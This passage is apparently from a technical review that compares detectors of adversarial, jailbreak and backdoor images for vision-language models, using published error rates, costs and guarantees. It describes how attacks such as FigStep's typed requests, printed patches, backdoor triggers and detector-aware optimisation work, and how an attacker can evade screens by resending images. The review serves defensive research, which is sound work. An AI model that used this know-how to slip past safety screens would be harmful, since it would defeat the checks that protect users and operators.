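JailGuard stopped about 37% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and CIDER stopped about 86%. In Zhang and colleagues' own test, JailGuard flagged 77% of attack images when it used only rotation, the same alteration Weng and colleagues used. JailGuard did somewhat better than 37% against attacks that write the harmful request visibly in the image, roughly halving the success rates of two of them, from 25.1% to 12.0% and from 22.2% to 11.7%. CIDER isn't designed for such attacks, and Weng and colleagues didn't test it on them.

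Yue Xu and Wenjie Wang worked on both *MMJ-Bench* and CIDER, so the comparison is independent of JailGuard's developers but not of CIDER's. *MMJ-Bench* tests JailGuard with rotated copies, so it doesn't show how well JailGuard would have done with randomly noised ones.

### The effect on ordinary questions

Weng and colleagues also ran both detectors on the ordinary questions in MM-Vet, which scores each answer from 0 to 1 and normally gives a refusal 0.

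| Model | No defence | JailGuard | CIDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Qwen-VL | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| MiniGPT-4 7B | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| MiniGPT-4 13B | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

On average, the models lost 38% of their score with JailGuard and 36% with CIDER. Nearly all of that loss must come from false alarms, because an input that passes the check gets its usual answer. The percentages are therefore rough estimates of the false-positive rate on questions that the models can answer.

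JailGuard's results vary greatly between models. On LLaVA-1.5 it flagged few inputs, whether attacks or ordinary questions, stopping 13% of the successful attacks in the first table and lowering the MM-Vet score by 6%. On the smaller MiniGPT-4 it stopped 52% of the attacks but lowered the score by 83%, so it seems to have flagged ordinary questions more often than jailbreaks.

Rotation probably explains some of these false alarms, since MM-Vet asks models to read text and say where objects are. Copies with random noise might disagree less. In Wang and colleagues' test, noise lowered InternVL2's MM-Vet score by less than a tenth.

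CIDER's false positive rate evidently depends on the question that accompanies the image. Xu and colleagues set its threshold so that 95% of clean images would pass when paired with harmful requests. On MM-Vet, where the questions are harmless, they measured a performance loss of about 30%, which suggests that the same threshold can reject several times as many clean images.

Weng and colleagues found that retraining did better than either detector. They fine-tuned four models on VLGuard, a set of safety examples, which cut the success rate of the attacks in the first table to between 2.3% and 3.6%. The MM-Vet scores of three models stayed the same or rose slightly, while MiniGPT-4 7B dropped from 0.23 to 0.20. Retraining took less than two hours per model on two GPUs. But it requires the model's weights, and it teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, which wouldn't help if an attacker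 only wants a false caption.

Some defences use noise without flagging anything. RESTA (randomized embedding smoothing and token aggregation) adds noise to the embeddings inside the model and combines the results into one answer meant to be safer. Like SmoothGuard's majority answer, it has no true-positive or false-positive rate, so we can compare it with a screen only by counting harmful answers and measuring the quality of ordinary ones, as Weng and colleagues did for the other defences.

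### Three more rivals

*MirrorCheck* (Fares, Ziu and colleagues, 2024) checks whether the model's description fits the image. It takes the model's caption, generates a new picture from it, and compares the embeddings of the two pictures. If an attack has made the model describe sunflowers as a bird, the new picture will show a bird and the embeddings will differ. The method uses only the model's text output, but it also needs its own image generator and one or more image encoders.

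NEARSIDE looks inside the model. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Effective and Efficient Adversarial Detection for Vision-Language Models via a Single Vector*, take the model's internal vector $E$ for the last word of the input, at the last layer of the language model. They compute it for $n$ pairs of adversarial and benign inputs and average the differences:

$$D=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(E^{i}_{\text{adv}}-E^{i}_{\text{benign}}\right)$$

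NEARSIDE measures how far a new input's vector extends along $D$, called the attacking direction, and flags the input if the value exceeds a threshold, the average over all training inputs. The operator needs access to the model's hidden states and a set of example attacks, 500 pairs in these tests. A direction learned on one model can be converted for use on another, but this still requires the second model's hidden states for benign inputs. The conversion also lowers average accuracy, from 83.1% to 69.5% on LLaVA and from 93.5% to 85.1% on MiniGPT-4.

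*JailDAM* (Nian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares each input with a stored list of unsafe concepts. GPT-4o writes the list from a content policy, with 40 concepts for each category of harm. CLIP turns the concepts, the image and the question into embeddings, and JailDAM computes how strongly the input matches each concept. A small network, trained only on safe inputs, learns to compress and reconstruct these patterns of matches. If it reconstructs a new pattern badly, JailDAM flags the input. During use, JailDAM also replaces rarely matched concepts with new ones derived from suspicious inputs. It needs no access to the protected model and no examples of attacks.

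### Why JailGuard's results differ so much

Researchers have compared all four rivals with JailGuard, and each comparison below comes from the group that developed the rival.

| Tested by | Attacks | Benign inputs | JailGuard's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues (CIDER) | Computed jailbreak images | None reported for JailGuard | Flags 32% to 94% of attacks |
| Fares and colleagues (MirrorCheck) | Images altered to cause false captions or answers | Unaltered images, same tasks | 79% to 89% accuracy |
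| Huang and colleagues (NEARSIDE) | Computed jailbreak images | Unaltered images with harmful requests | 46% to 58% accuracy |
| Nian and colleagues (JailDAM) | Mostly harmful text or scenes placed in images | MM-Vet questions | AUC of 48% |

JailGuard's accuracy ranges from fairly good to no better than guessing, and seems to depend heavily on the protected model and the choice of benign inputs.

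Xu and colleagues ran JailGuard on five models with 800 pairs of an adversarial image and a harmful request. It flagged 32.25% of the pairs with InstructBLIP, 39.5% with LLaVA-1.5, 69.5% with MiniGPT-4, 77.5% with Qwen-VL and 94% with GPT-4V. CIDER flagged 79.69% whichever model it protected, because it doesn't use the model's answers. Xu and colleagues attribute the variation in JailGuard's detection rate to how well each model's safety training works. GPT-4V usually refuses harmful requests, and JailGuard flags any input for which every copy gets a refusal. Many of the pairs it flagged with GPT-4V may therefore have failed even without a screen.

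The same rule may have lowered JailGuard's measured accuracy in the NEARSIDE comparison. Huang and colleagues paired every benign image with a harmful request and kept only the cases where the model's answer was harmless, which will often have been a refusal. JailGuard's reported results imply that it flagged 42% to 68% of these benign inputs. If many of those flags came from refusals, the test counted harmless flags as errors.

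NEARSIDE has much lower false-positive rates on the same data, between 0 and about 9%. But its training images came from the same attack as the test images, and its threshold didn't always work on new requests. On one of LLaVA's three test sets, it caught only 43% of the attacks. Huang and colleagues note that a different threshold would have raised this to 87.6%, but an operator wouldn't know the right value in advance.

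In the JailDAM comparison, JailGuard's AUC was 48%, meaning it tended to rate MM-Vet questions as slightly more suspicious than the attacks. This fits the *MMJ-Bench* results for MiniGPT-4, the model Nian and colleagues also used to run JailGuard. JailDAM's AUC was 95.5%, but the attacks and benign questions came from different datasets, which may differ in many ways unrelated to safety. Another table in the same paper gives lower figures for JailDAM on two of the three attack sets, with an AUC of 87.3% instead of 94.7% on one. Since few of these attacks use a computed pattern, the test isn't a good guide to how either detector handles adversarial images.

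JailGuard got its best results in the MirrorCheck comparison, which tested attacks that cause false captions and answers instead of jailbreaks. Fares and colleagues tested each method on 1,000 altered and 1,000 clean images for each of 12 combinations of model and attack. Average accuracy was 83% for both JailGuard and CIDER, 85% for DPS and 90.5% for the randomised version of MirrorCheck. DPS compares the model's answers about cropped copies of an image. Feature squeezing, a 2018 method for image classifiers, got between 51% and 65% when adapted to compare captions.

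MirrorCheck's reported accuracy is probably a little too high, because Fares and colleagues tried 15 settings for each combination, and in ten of the 12 cases the reported figure matches the best of them. MirrorCheck was also less accurate than both other detectors on MiniGPT-4 (67% against 85%) and on OpenFlamingo. CIDER's 83% is surprising, since a captioning task has no harmful request for the image to resemble. CIDER may detect these images for a different reason than the one Xu and colleagues propose.

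### Time per image

With JailGuard, the model writes eight answers before the screen can decide, and a ninth if the image passes. Xu and colleagues measured the total time for one input, with answers of up to 300 tokens (words or parts of words):

| Model | No defence | With CIDER | With JailGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 6.39 s | 7.41 s | 53.21 s |
| InstructBLIP | 5.46 s | 6.48 s | 47.83 s |
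| MiniGPT-4 | 37.00 s | 38.02 s | 313.78 s |
| Qwen-VL | 6.02 s | 7.04 s | 48.48 s |
| GPT-4V | 7.55 s | 8.57 s | 61.04 s |

CIDER adds 1.02 seconds regardless of the model or the length of the answer, while JailGuard makes each input take eight to nine times as long. An operator with enough processors could generate JailGuard's eight answers at the same time, which would shorten the wait but not reduce the computation. A company that pays a provider for each answer would still pay for all eight.

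NEARSIDE takes 0.14 seconds per input on LLaVA. In a test on 20 inputs, Huang and colleagues found that it processed at least 41 times as many inputs per second as JailGuard on LLaVA, and at least 132 times as many on MiniGPT-4. In principle, NEARSIDE could add almost no computation, because it uses hidden states that the model already computes before writing the first word of its answer.

JailDAM runs only CLIP and a small network, and it takes 15 minutes to train. Nian and colleagues report that it is about 60 times faster than the next-fastest detector they tested, a model fine-tuned on VLGuard, so the gap in speed between JailDAM and JailGuard must be even larger.

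MirrorCheck takes about 15 seconds per image: 0.2 to write the caption, 5 to generate the new picture and 10 to compare embeddings. Fares and colleagues write that generating the picture in 10 steps instead of 50 reduces the total to 1.2 seconds. That figure seems to leave out the comparison, since the caption would still take 0.2 seconds and the picture would take 1. With the comparison, the total would be about 11 seconds unless the operator also used fewer encoders.

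These times come from different machines, so only the large differences are meaningful. The comparisons above also leave out two faster noise-based screens, so they aren't evidence that such screens are slow in general. The strong-noise test for CLIP needs one extra run of the image encoder, and the response-profile detector takes 29 milliseconds with its three altered copies.

### What a flag means when attacks are rare

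The earlier examples with 10 adversarial images in 10,000 follow from a general formula. Let $\pi$ be the share of incoming images that are adversarial, $T$ the true-positive rate and $F$ the false-positive rate. The share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi T}{\pi T+(1-\pi)F}$$

At the same rate of 1 adversarial image in 1,000, a batch of 100,000 images contains 100 adversarial ones and 99,900 benign ones.

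| Screen | Adversarial images flagged | Benign images flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% true positives, 20% false positives | 80 | 19,980 | 0.4% |
| 93% true positives, 5% false positives | 93 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| 80% true positives, 0.1% false positives | 80 | 100 | 44% |

The first row is close to the result Zhang and colleagues report for JailGuard with a single kind of alteration, and the second is close to the response-profile detector's result on PGD images. Even in the second row, only about one flag in 55 is correct.

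An operator who blocks every flagged image would block one benign image in five with the first screen and one in 20 with the second. Few services could accept either rate. In the third row, the true-positive rate is no higher than in the first, but the false-positive rate falls to 0.1%, or one benign image in 1,000, so nearly half of the flags are correct.

The true share of adversarial images is usually unknown and may be much higher for some users. If 1 image in 10 from a suspicious account is adversarial, 31% of the first screen's flags on that account would be correct. An operator could apply the same screen more strictly to such accounts.

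A weak screen can still be useful for choosing which images get a second check. Suppose the operator runs the second screen in the table on every image, then runs the first screen only on the images it flags. If the two screens' errors are independent, the pair catches 74% of adversarial images and wrongly flags 1% of benign ones. About 7% of the final flags are correct, and a human reviewer would see 1,073 images per 100,000 instead of 5,088. The improvement would be smaller if both screens misclassify the same images, which may happen in practice.

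The detector that needs less compute should run first. If it flags 5% of images and only those go to JailGuard, the model writes an average of 0.4 extra answers per incoming image. If JailGuard ran first, the model would write eight extra answers for every image, including the vast majority that are benign.

These calculations also show why accuracy on a test set with similar numbers of adversarial and benign images is a poor measure. On one of MiniGPT-4's test sets, NEARSIDE had an accuracy of 81.1%, catching 63% of attacks and flagging about 1% of benign inputs. JailGuard with grayscale copies had the same accuracy in Zhang and colleagues' test, but caught 77% of attacks and flagged 16% of benign images. If 1 image in 1,000 were adversarial and these rates held, about 6% of NEARSIDE's flags would be correct, compared with 0.5% of JailGuard's.

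NEARSIDE made no errors on another of MiniGPT-4's test sets, but that set had only 500 benign inputs. Like ImageBind's perfect scores, this result doesn't rule out errors. The true false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.6%, and then only about one flag in seven would be correct at the same rate of attack. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 benign inputs with no false alarms, and those inputs would have to resemble the images and questions that the operator's users send.

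## Which images does the screen get wrong?

The screen tends to flag benign images when the model's answers about them change easily, and it misses adversarial images that still have their effect on the model after being altered.

### Benign images with small details

Noise obscures small objects more than large ones, because a model can average over the many pixels of a large object. Suppose an object in a greyscale image is 0.1 brighter than its background, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the noise added to each pixel has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the object covers 400 pixels, the noise in its average brightness has a standard deviation of 0.1/√400, or 0.005, and the object stays clear. If it covers 4 pixels, the standard deviation is 0.05, half the difference in brightness, so the object will nearly vanish in some copies. The model may then give different answers for different copies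 when asked about a distant traffic light or the small print on a bottle.

Wang and colleagues broke down three models' MM-Vet scores by skill, first with the original images and then with noise at σ = 0.1:

| Skill | InternVL2-8B | LLaVA-1.5-7B | MiniGPT-4-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 53.5 → 47.1 | 37.9 → 36.3 | 34.9 → 29.0 |
| Reading text | 71.9 → 66.8 | 23.9 → 21.9 | 13.5 → 16.9 |
| Knowledge | 40.4 → 35.1 | 20.4 → 18.3 | 27.4 → 20.5 |
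| Writing | 44.6 → 39.2 | 23.6 → 21.2 | 27.1 → 22.5 |
| Spatial questions | 69.7 → 61.1 | 28.5 → 25.7 | 19.1 → 20.7 |
| Maths | 65.4 → 53.5 | 11.5 → 3.8 | 7.7 → 7.7 |
| All questions | 59.9 → 54.4 | 33.0 → 31.3 | 26.7 → 24.0 |

InternVL2 lost most on maths, perhaps because one misread digit makes the whole answer wrong. LLaVA's large fall on maths may come down to two questions, since its scores match a drop from 3 right answers to 1 out of 26. Fine detail can't be the whole explanation, because InternVL2 lost 7% of its score for reading text and 12% of its score for recognition, which should depend less on thin strokes.

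Noise lowered InternVL2's average score by 5.5 points. No answer can lose more than 100 points, so noise changed the score of at least 5.5% of its answers. Average scores understate how many answers changed, because improvements offset declines. MiniGPT-4 read text better with noise, and a screen that looks for disagreement would flag those improvements too. The models always chose the most likely next word in this test, so random word choice doesn't explain the changes.

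Wang and colleagues didn't run a detector on these answers, and a changed answer doesn't always cause a false alarm. For example, a wrong digit in a long reply barely changes the average of its word vectors. But a disturbance of this size could still be too much for an operator who needs a false-positive rate near 0.1%.

### Benign images between two labels

A matching model can have the same problem with a large, sharp picture when two labels fit almost equally well. Suppose the model gives a photograph of a dog a probability of 52% for one breed and 45% for another, so the margin between them is ln(0.52/0.45), or about 0.14. If the margin's sensitivity is 10, as for the benign image in the earlier calculation, noise with σ = 0.04 changes the label of about 36% of copies. A screen with ten copies would flag the photograph 99% of the time.

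The linear formula predicts this, but the published accuracies for ImageBind's label test don't show how often it happens, because they come from ten classes that are easy to tell apart.

A screen could avoid such false alarms by ignoring a switch to any label that already had, say, a 20% probability before noise was added. Copies of the dog photograph switch between two breeds that already had similar probabilities, whereas ImageBind gave the true label of the altered tench photographs a probability of about one in a billion or less. But the rule would miss some adversarial images, because an attack such as FAB stops just across the decision boundary, where the false and true labels have similar probabilities.

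### Answers that vary without any noise

A matching model gives the same image the same label every time, apart from tiny rounding differences, but an answering model's replies to one image can vary even without noise. How much they vary depends on the question as well as the image. A request for a story allows a far wider range of replies than a request to count the chairs.

An operator can measure this variation by asking the same question about the unaltered image several times. Let $D$ be the average disagreement between pairs of answers, for instance 1 minus their cosine similarity. The corrected score is

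$$E=D_{\text{copies}}-D_{\text{repeats}}$$

With made-up numbers, the correction can reverse the order of two images:

| Image and question | Disagreement among repeats | Disagreement among noisy copies | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign photograph, "tell a story about this" | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial photograph, "what is this?" | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.18 |

Without the correction, the benign photograph looks more suspicious than the adversarial one. With it, the adversarial photograph stands out clearly.

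If the screen uses the largest disagreement, as JailGuard does, it should collect as many answers from repeats as from noisy copies. Adding eight repeats to eight copies would double the computation. An operator can avoid most of that increase by running the repeats only for images that the first test flags. If that test flags about 21% of benign images, as JailGuard did, the repeats add an average of 1.7 answers per benign image.

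The correction could also hide real attacks. A jailbreak image that only sometimes works will produce both refusals and harmful answers even without noise, and subtracting that variation removes part of the evidence. The screens described so far don't include this correction, so its effect on either error rate is inferred, not measured.

Having the model always choose the most likely word removes most of the variation without extra computation. However, the screen then tests the model under different settings from those used to answer the user, and may miss an attack that works only on some runs.

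### Noise can make replies less safe

On a benign image, noise can also make the model's answer more harmful. In Wang and colleagues' test with toxic prompts, noise at σ = 0.1 raised the share of toxic replies from 50.5% to 57.2% on InternVL2 and from 57.7% to 60.1% on LLaVA-1.5, as well as by nine points on MiniGPT-4. They then tested four newer models at three noise levels:

| Model | No noise | σ = 0.12 | σ = 0.20 | σ = 0.27 |
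|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-Vision-11B | 45.4% | 46.4% | 47.6% | 48.5% |
| Ivy-VLM-3B | 29.9% | 35.5% | 40.3% | 42.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 36.8% | 39.3% | 39.5% | 46.1% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 43.9% | 51.5% | 52.8% | 54.0% |

More noise doesn't always mean more toxic replies. MiniGPT-4's rate of toxic replies rose from 34.8% to 38.5% at σ = 0.06 and to 46.3% at σ = 0.20, then fell to 44.1% at σ = 0.29.

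Some of the increases are small enough to be chance. MiniGPT-4's rate without noise had a spread of ±1.6 points over three runs, so the 2.4-point rise on LLaVA-1.5 and the first step on LLaMA-3.2 are weak evidence by themselves. The larger rises on the other models are hard to explain by chance. The test counts toxic wording, so it doesn't directly show that noise makes a model refuse fewer harmful requests.

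Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to the lack of noisy images in many of these models' training. They fine-tuned the original three models on general and safety examples, adding noise with σ between 0.01 and 0.15 to 70% of the images. This took about three hours per model on one graphics processor. Afterwards, MiniGPT-4 gave toxic replies to 16.0% of the prompts without noise and 16.5% with it. InternVL2 improved less, to 29.9% without noise and 34.5% with it. When they fine-tuned InternVL2 on the older VLGuard examples instead, noise still raised its rate from 27.7% to 39.9%. The two training sets differ in more than noise, but the results fit their explanation.

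Training on noisy images should also reduce false alarms, because a model that tolerates noise will answer noisy copies of a benign image more consistently. A screen is still needed, because adversarial images with a budget of 32/255 drew toxic replies to between 54% and 71% of the prompts on the three retrained models. The training also didn't make JailGuard more effective on LLaVA, the only model in that comparison. JailGuard lowered the rate of toxic replies by 14 points on the noise-trained version and by 18 points on the version trained on VLGuard.

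The model may reply safely to a harmless image but unsafely to one of its noisy copies. The operator of any screen should therefore never show users the replies to the copies, and should switch off any ability the model has to send messages or run programs while it processes them. SmoothGuard usually returns the reply to one of its nine noisy copies, so it could make replies to harmless images less safe.

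### Harmful requests in legible text or pictures

Some jailbreak images contain no computed pattern. FigStep, one of the attacks in *MMJ-Bench*, writes the harmful request on a blank image as the title of a numbered list with empty items, then asks the model to fill in the list. The attack relies on the model reading the image correctly, and noise leaves large print readable. InternVL2 kept 93% of its text-reading score at σ = 0.1. If the attack works on the original, it will probably work on most noisy copies, and their answers will agree.

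That prediction is about random noise, but Weng and colleagues ran JailGuard with copies rotated by up to 180 degrees, and rotation can make text much harder to read. On average, JailGuard stopped a larger share of FigStep attacks than of attacks with computed patterns.

Individual results vary widely around the average. JailGuard lowered the FigStep attack's success rate only from 50.5% to 38.5% on LLaVA-1.5 and from 26.5% to 23.5% on LLaVA-1.6. The rate fell from 42.0% to 9.0% on Qwen-VL, but JailGuard also halved that model's score on ordinary questions.

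FigStep's success rate on MiniGPT-4 was low from the start because the model misinterpreted the task. Its output was often an apology for being unable to generate an image, which JailGuard's refusal rule may well flag. FigStep works better on models that are better at reading text in images, and those models would presumably read the noisy copies better too.

Other attacks show the harmful subject in a picture. The MM-SafetyBench attack combines a generated picture related to the request with written keywords. JailGuard lowered its success rate from 27.0% to 23.5% on LLaVA-1.5 and from 34.5% to 21.0% on LLaVA-1.6. Hades adds a computed pattern to a similar mix of picture and text, and its average success rate fell from 26.4% to about 16%. Noise might disrupt the pattern in a Hades image, but the picture and text would remain.

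A defence that deals with the meaning of the input suits these attacks better. AdaShield adds a safety instruction to the prompt and needs no noisy copies. In Weng and colleagues' tests, it cut the average attack success rate to 0.9% for FigStep and 2.0% for MM-SafetyBench. It halved LLaVA-1.5's score on ordinary questions, but the other five models' scores fell only slightly or rose.

### Visible patches and backdoor triggers

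An attacker can also change the pixels in one small area by any amount, for example with a printed sticker. Noise with σ = 0.1 barely changes the appearance of a patch whose pixel values span the full range. A patch designed for printing also has to work from different distances and in different light, which probably makes it less sensitive to noise. The screen is therefore likely to miss these patches, but this is an inference from how the patches and the noise work. Cropping or masking would be a better test because some copies would lose the patch.

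In a backdoor attack, the attacker tampers with training so that the model learns to respond to a chosen pattern, called the trigger, and to behave normally without it. Because the model learns this response from many examples, an image with the trigger needn't lie near a decision boundary. If it doesn't, the geometric arguments for noise give no reason to expect the model's answers to change on the noisy copies.

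Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, measured how well triggers survive blurring and geometric changes. They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on 3,000 examples, half of which contained a trigger. For the four attacks below, the model learned to reply "You have been hacked lol." whenever an image contained the trigger. The table shows how often triggered images still produced that reply after each kind of change, on visual questions (VQAv2) and captions (COCO).

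| Trigger | Questions, blur | Questions, geometric | Captions, blur | Captions, geometric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible patch (BadNet) | 100% | 82.8% | 84.8% | 31.3% |
| Pattern blended over the image (Blended) | 100% | 97.7% | 97.3% | 87.5% |
| Invisible, different for each image (ISSBA) | 98.4% | 100% | 99.6% | 43.8% |
| Imperceptible (WaNet) | 99.2% | 92.6% | 99.2% | 59.4% |

These figures are survival rates for single altered images, and the test didn't include a screen that compares copies. Such a screen passes an image if the model gives the same fixed reply to every copy, so a screen using blurred copies would miss nearly all of these attacks on visual questions. Geometric changes are more promising than the table suggests. A visible patch survives them 82.8% of the time, so if each of eight copies had that chance independently, all eight would keep the false reply for 22% of images.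 The real share would be higher if the patch survives every change on some images.

The same kinds of alteration worked much better on a backdoored CLIP, so screens for models that match images with text may miss fewer triggers. Zhang, Yang and colleagues found that in LLaVA, the trigger shifts attention (the weight the model gives to each part of its input) from the question towards the image. Their detector checks the middle layers for this shift and caught nearly every triggered image. It needs access to the model's internals and benign images for comparison (200 by default).

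Some triggers are fragile. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) introduced BadVision, whose trigger is one faint pattern, with a budget of 8/255, that works on any image. The backdoored image encoder gives a triggered image an embedding close to that of a picture the attacker has chosen, so the language model describes that picture instead.

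*A noise-based defense for stealthy backdoor attacks in large vision-language models* (Donohue, 2026), a master's thesis from the University of Massachusetts Dartmouth, tested several image alterations against the BadVision attack. Noise that changes individual pixel values moved the embedding significantly away from the attacker's target and lowered the attack's success rate. Geometric and colour-channel changes had only a limited effect.

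Donohue tested a defence that passes the noisy image to the model, so the thesis is only indirect evidence for a screen. It suggests that noisy copies would reveal a BadVision trigger where rotated copies might not. To detect the trigger this way, the screen must also compare the copies with the original image.

An operator can test for a backdoor with a fixed reply by altering the question instead of the image. In *Probing Semantic Insensitivity for Inference-Time Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Large Language Model*, Rong, Huang and colleagues replace every word of the question with a random one and run the model again. The answer normally changes and the model's confidence drops if the image is benign, but both stay almost the same if the image contains the trigger, so the detector flags images where they are stable. BadVision would probably escape this test, because its false answers still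 depend on the question.

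## Does the screen hold against an attacker who knows of it?

Printed patches, typed requests and backdoor triggers can get past a screen even if their makers did not plan for one. An attacker who knows about the screen can search for an image that both misleads the model and passes the screen. How hard that is depends on how much the attacker knows.

### Three kinds of attacker

An unaware attacker tries only to mislead the model. An attacker who knows the method knows how the screen makes its copies, computes its score and sets its threshold, but can't predict its random numbers. A fully informed attacker can predict those too, for example because the operator starts the random number generator from the same point every time. A screen that uses only fixed alterations, such as a horizontal flip, has no random numbers to predict, so any attacker who knows the method is fully informed.

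Keeping the random draws secret gives limited protection. Someone who knows the method can run the screen privately with other random numbers, and an image that passes nearly all of those trials will probably pass the operator's screen too. An attacker can also send the same image repeatedly, because each attempt gets a new draw. If a screen flags a certain image 80% of the time, the chance that at least one of five attempts gets through is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The operator can prevent this by rejecting images it has already flagged or by blocking the sender.

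Earlier detectors for image classifiers generally failed once attackers took them into account, as Carlini and Wagner found in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017). The tests on vision-language models cover different kinds of attacker:

| Test | What the attacker knew | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Label test on ImageBind | Nothing about the screen | 100% accuracy for σ from 0.04 to 0.3 |
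| JailGuard on images | Nothing about the screen | 82.9% accuracy |
| JailGuard on text prompts | How it chooses which sentences to alter most, but not the random changes | 78.5% to 84% of attacks flagged |
| MirrorCheck on captions | The method and all the candidate models, but not the random draws | 71% to 99% accuracy |
| Response-profile detector | The detector, but perhaps not the random draws | AUC of 76.9% to 86.0% |

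None of these tests clearly covers a fully informed attacker.

JailGuard's test against an informed attacker used only text. Zhang and colleagues took 200 text attacks on GPT-3.5 and changed them to mislead the step that picks out a prompt's important sentences. The detection rate fell from 90% to 84% for one way of altering the text, and by at most two percentage points for the other three. But the attacker didn't try to make the model's answers to the eight copies agree, which an image would have to do to pass the screen. JailGuard's image alterations also don't include a step that picks out important parts.

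MirrorCheck compares an image with a picture generated from the model's caption. It doesn't use noisy copies, but it does choose its image encoders at random and add noise to their weights. Fares and colleagues tested it against an attacker who knew the ten possible encoders but not which ones the screen would use. At the highest noise level, accuracy rose from 71% with one encoder to 99% with ten. With ten encoders the screen uses the whole pool, so the attacker knows which ones it will choose. The improvement must therefore come from having more encoders to fool, not from secrecy about the choice.

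That test used only ten image-target pairs. A screen that catches ten out of ten adversarial images could still miss up to 26% of such images in general. The 99% accuracy also looks too high, because MirrorCheck's accuracy against one ordinary attack was only about 92% on the same captioning model with the same number of encoders. An attacker who knows of the screen can still use the ordinary attack, so the screen's accuracy against the strongest possible attack can't be higher than its accuracy against the ordinary one. Either ten pairs were too few to measure the difference, or the attack in that test was weaker than it could have been.

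### The response-profile detector

The clearest evidence comes from the detector that combines responses to 70 general prompts with two measurements of stability. Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested it against attacks that took the detector into account. The table compares the AUCs under these attacks with those from the standard test, in which the attacker did not know about the detector.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, unaware | CIFAR-10, detector-aware | STL-10, unaware | STL-10, detector-aware |
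|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 98.87% | 82.4% | 98.02% | 86.0% |
| C&W | 99.59% | 78.6% | 98.23% | 81.4% |
| Flow | 99.91% | 76.9% | 99.48% | 84.1% |

When CIFAR-10 images altered by the Flow attack were paired with benign images, the altered image scored lower in about one pair in 1,100 if the attack didn't account for the detector, and in nearly one pair in four if it did.

The attacker's knowledge may not explain the whole fall, because the two tests differ in other ways. The detector-aware test used a variant of the ViT-B/16 image encoder and its own limits on the number of images. The encoder probably matters little. In the standard test, switching between three encoders changed the CIFAR-10 AUC for these attacks by at most 2.3 points, while the CIFAR-10 falls in the table are 16 to 23 points. A smaller training set could account for more of the fall, but the published results don't separate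 its effect from that of the attacker's knowledge.

If the scores of benign and adversarial images are assumed to follow two bell curves of equal width, the true-positive rate can be roughly estimated from the AUC. Estimates made this way are within 1.2 points of the true-positive rates in Vashagh and Razavi-Far's ablation. For an AUC of 82.4%, the estimated true-positive rate is about 37% at a false-positive rate of 5%, compared with the 93% they measured for PGD attacks by an attacker unaware of the screen. If 1 image in 1,000 were adversarial, fewer than 1% of flagged images would be adversarial.

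Four rival detectors, which measure where an image's embedding lies relative to other images' embeddings, did worse in the same test, with average AUCs of 65.6% to 69.3% on CIFAR-10 and 64.8% to 75.2% on STL-10. The response profile therefore retains some value against an informed attacker. How much of that value comes from the altered copies is unknown, because the ablation used only attacks designed without knowledge of the screen.

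Vashagh and Razavi-Far describe the attack only as including "detector-aware optimization". They don't say whether the attacker could predict the alterations, or how many of the resulting images still misled the model. A stronger attack could lower the AUC further, so these figures are best read as upper limits on the detector's worst-case performance.

### What agreement among noisy copies guarantees

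Randomised smoothing can use noisy copies to provide a mathematical guarantee that holds even against a fully informed attacker. It replaces a classifier's answer with the label that the classifier gives most often to noisy copies of the image. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) gives the intuition that predictions that stay stable under noise are also harder to attack. The theorem behind this intuition establishes how large a change to the image the guarantee covers.

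Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, consider a classifier that gives one label to a share $p_A$ of all possible noisy copies and gives no other label to more than a share $p_B$. They prove that the majority label stays the same for every image within a distance of

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function $\Phi$. The other labels together can't have more than the remaining share of copies. If we write $p$ for $p_A$ and take $p_B=1-p$, the distance becomes

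$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

The proof looks for the classifier whose majority label is easiest to change. Among all classifiers that give the label to a share $p$ of copies, this is one with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. If the change has length $L$, the share of copies that keep the label falls to

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{L}{\sigma}\right)$$

This share stays above one half as long as $L < \sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. Any other classifier does at least as well, so the guarantee holds regardless of how the model works internally.

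With σ = 0.25 and $p$ = 0.99, the guaranteed distance is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. An attack that uses its full budget of 8/255 on a 224 by 224 image has a length of 12.2, which is 21 times the guaranteed distance. Even a budget of 1/255 allows a length of 1.5. An attack that changed every pixel value equally would stay within 0.58 only if it changed each value by less than half of 1/255.

More noise doesn't solve the problem, because guaranteeing a distance of 12.2 with 99% agreement would require a noise level (σ) of about 5.2, more than five times the full range of pixel values. At the lowest noise level that worked for ImageBind's label test, 0.04, the guaranteed distance is only 0.09.

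These calculations also assume that the operator knows $p$, but the operator can't determine it from a handful of copies. Cohen and colleagues give a formula for when all the copies get the same label. The table applies it with σ = 0.25 and 95% confidence.

| Copies, all with the same label | Lower limit on $p$ | Guaranteed distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74.1% | 0.16 |
| 100 | 97.0% | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 0.69 |
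| 100,000 | 99.997% | 1.00 |

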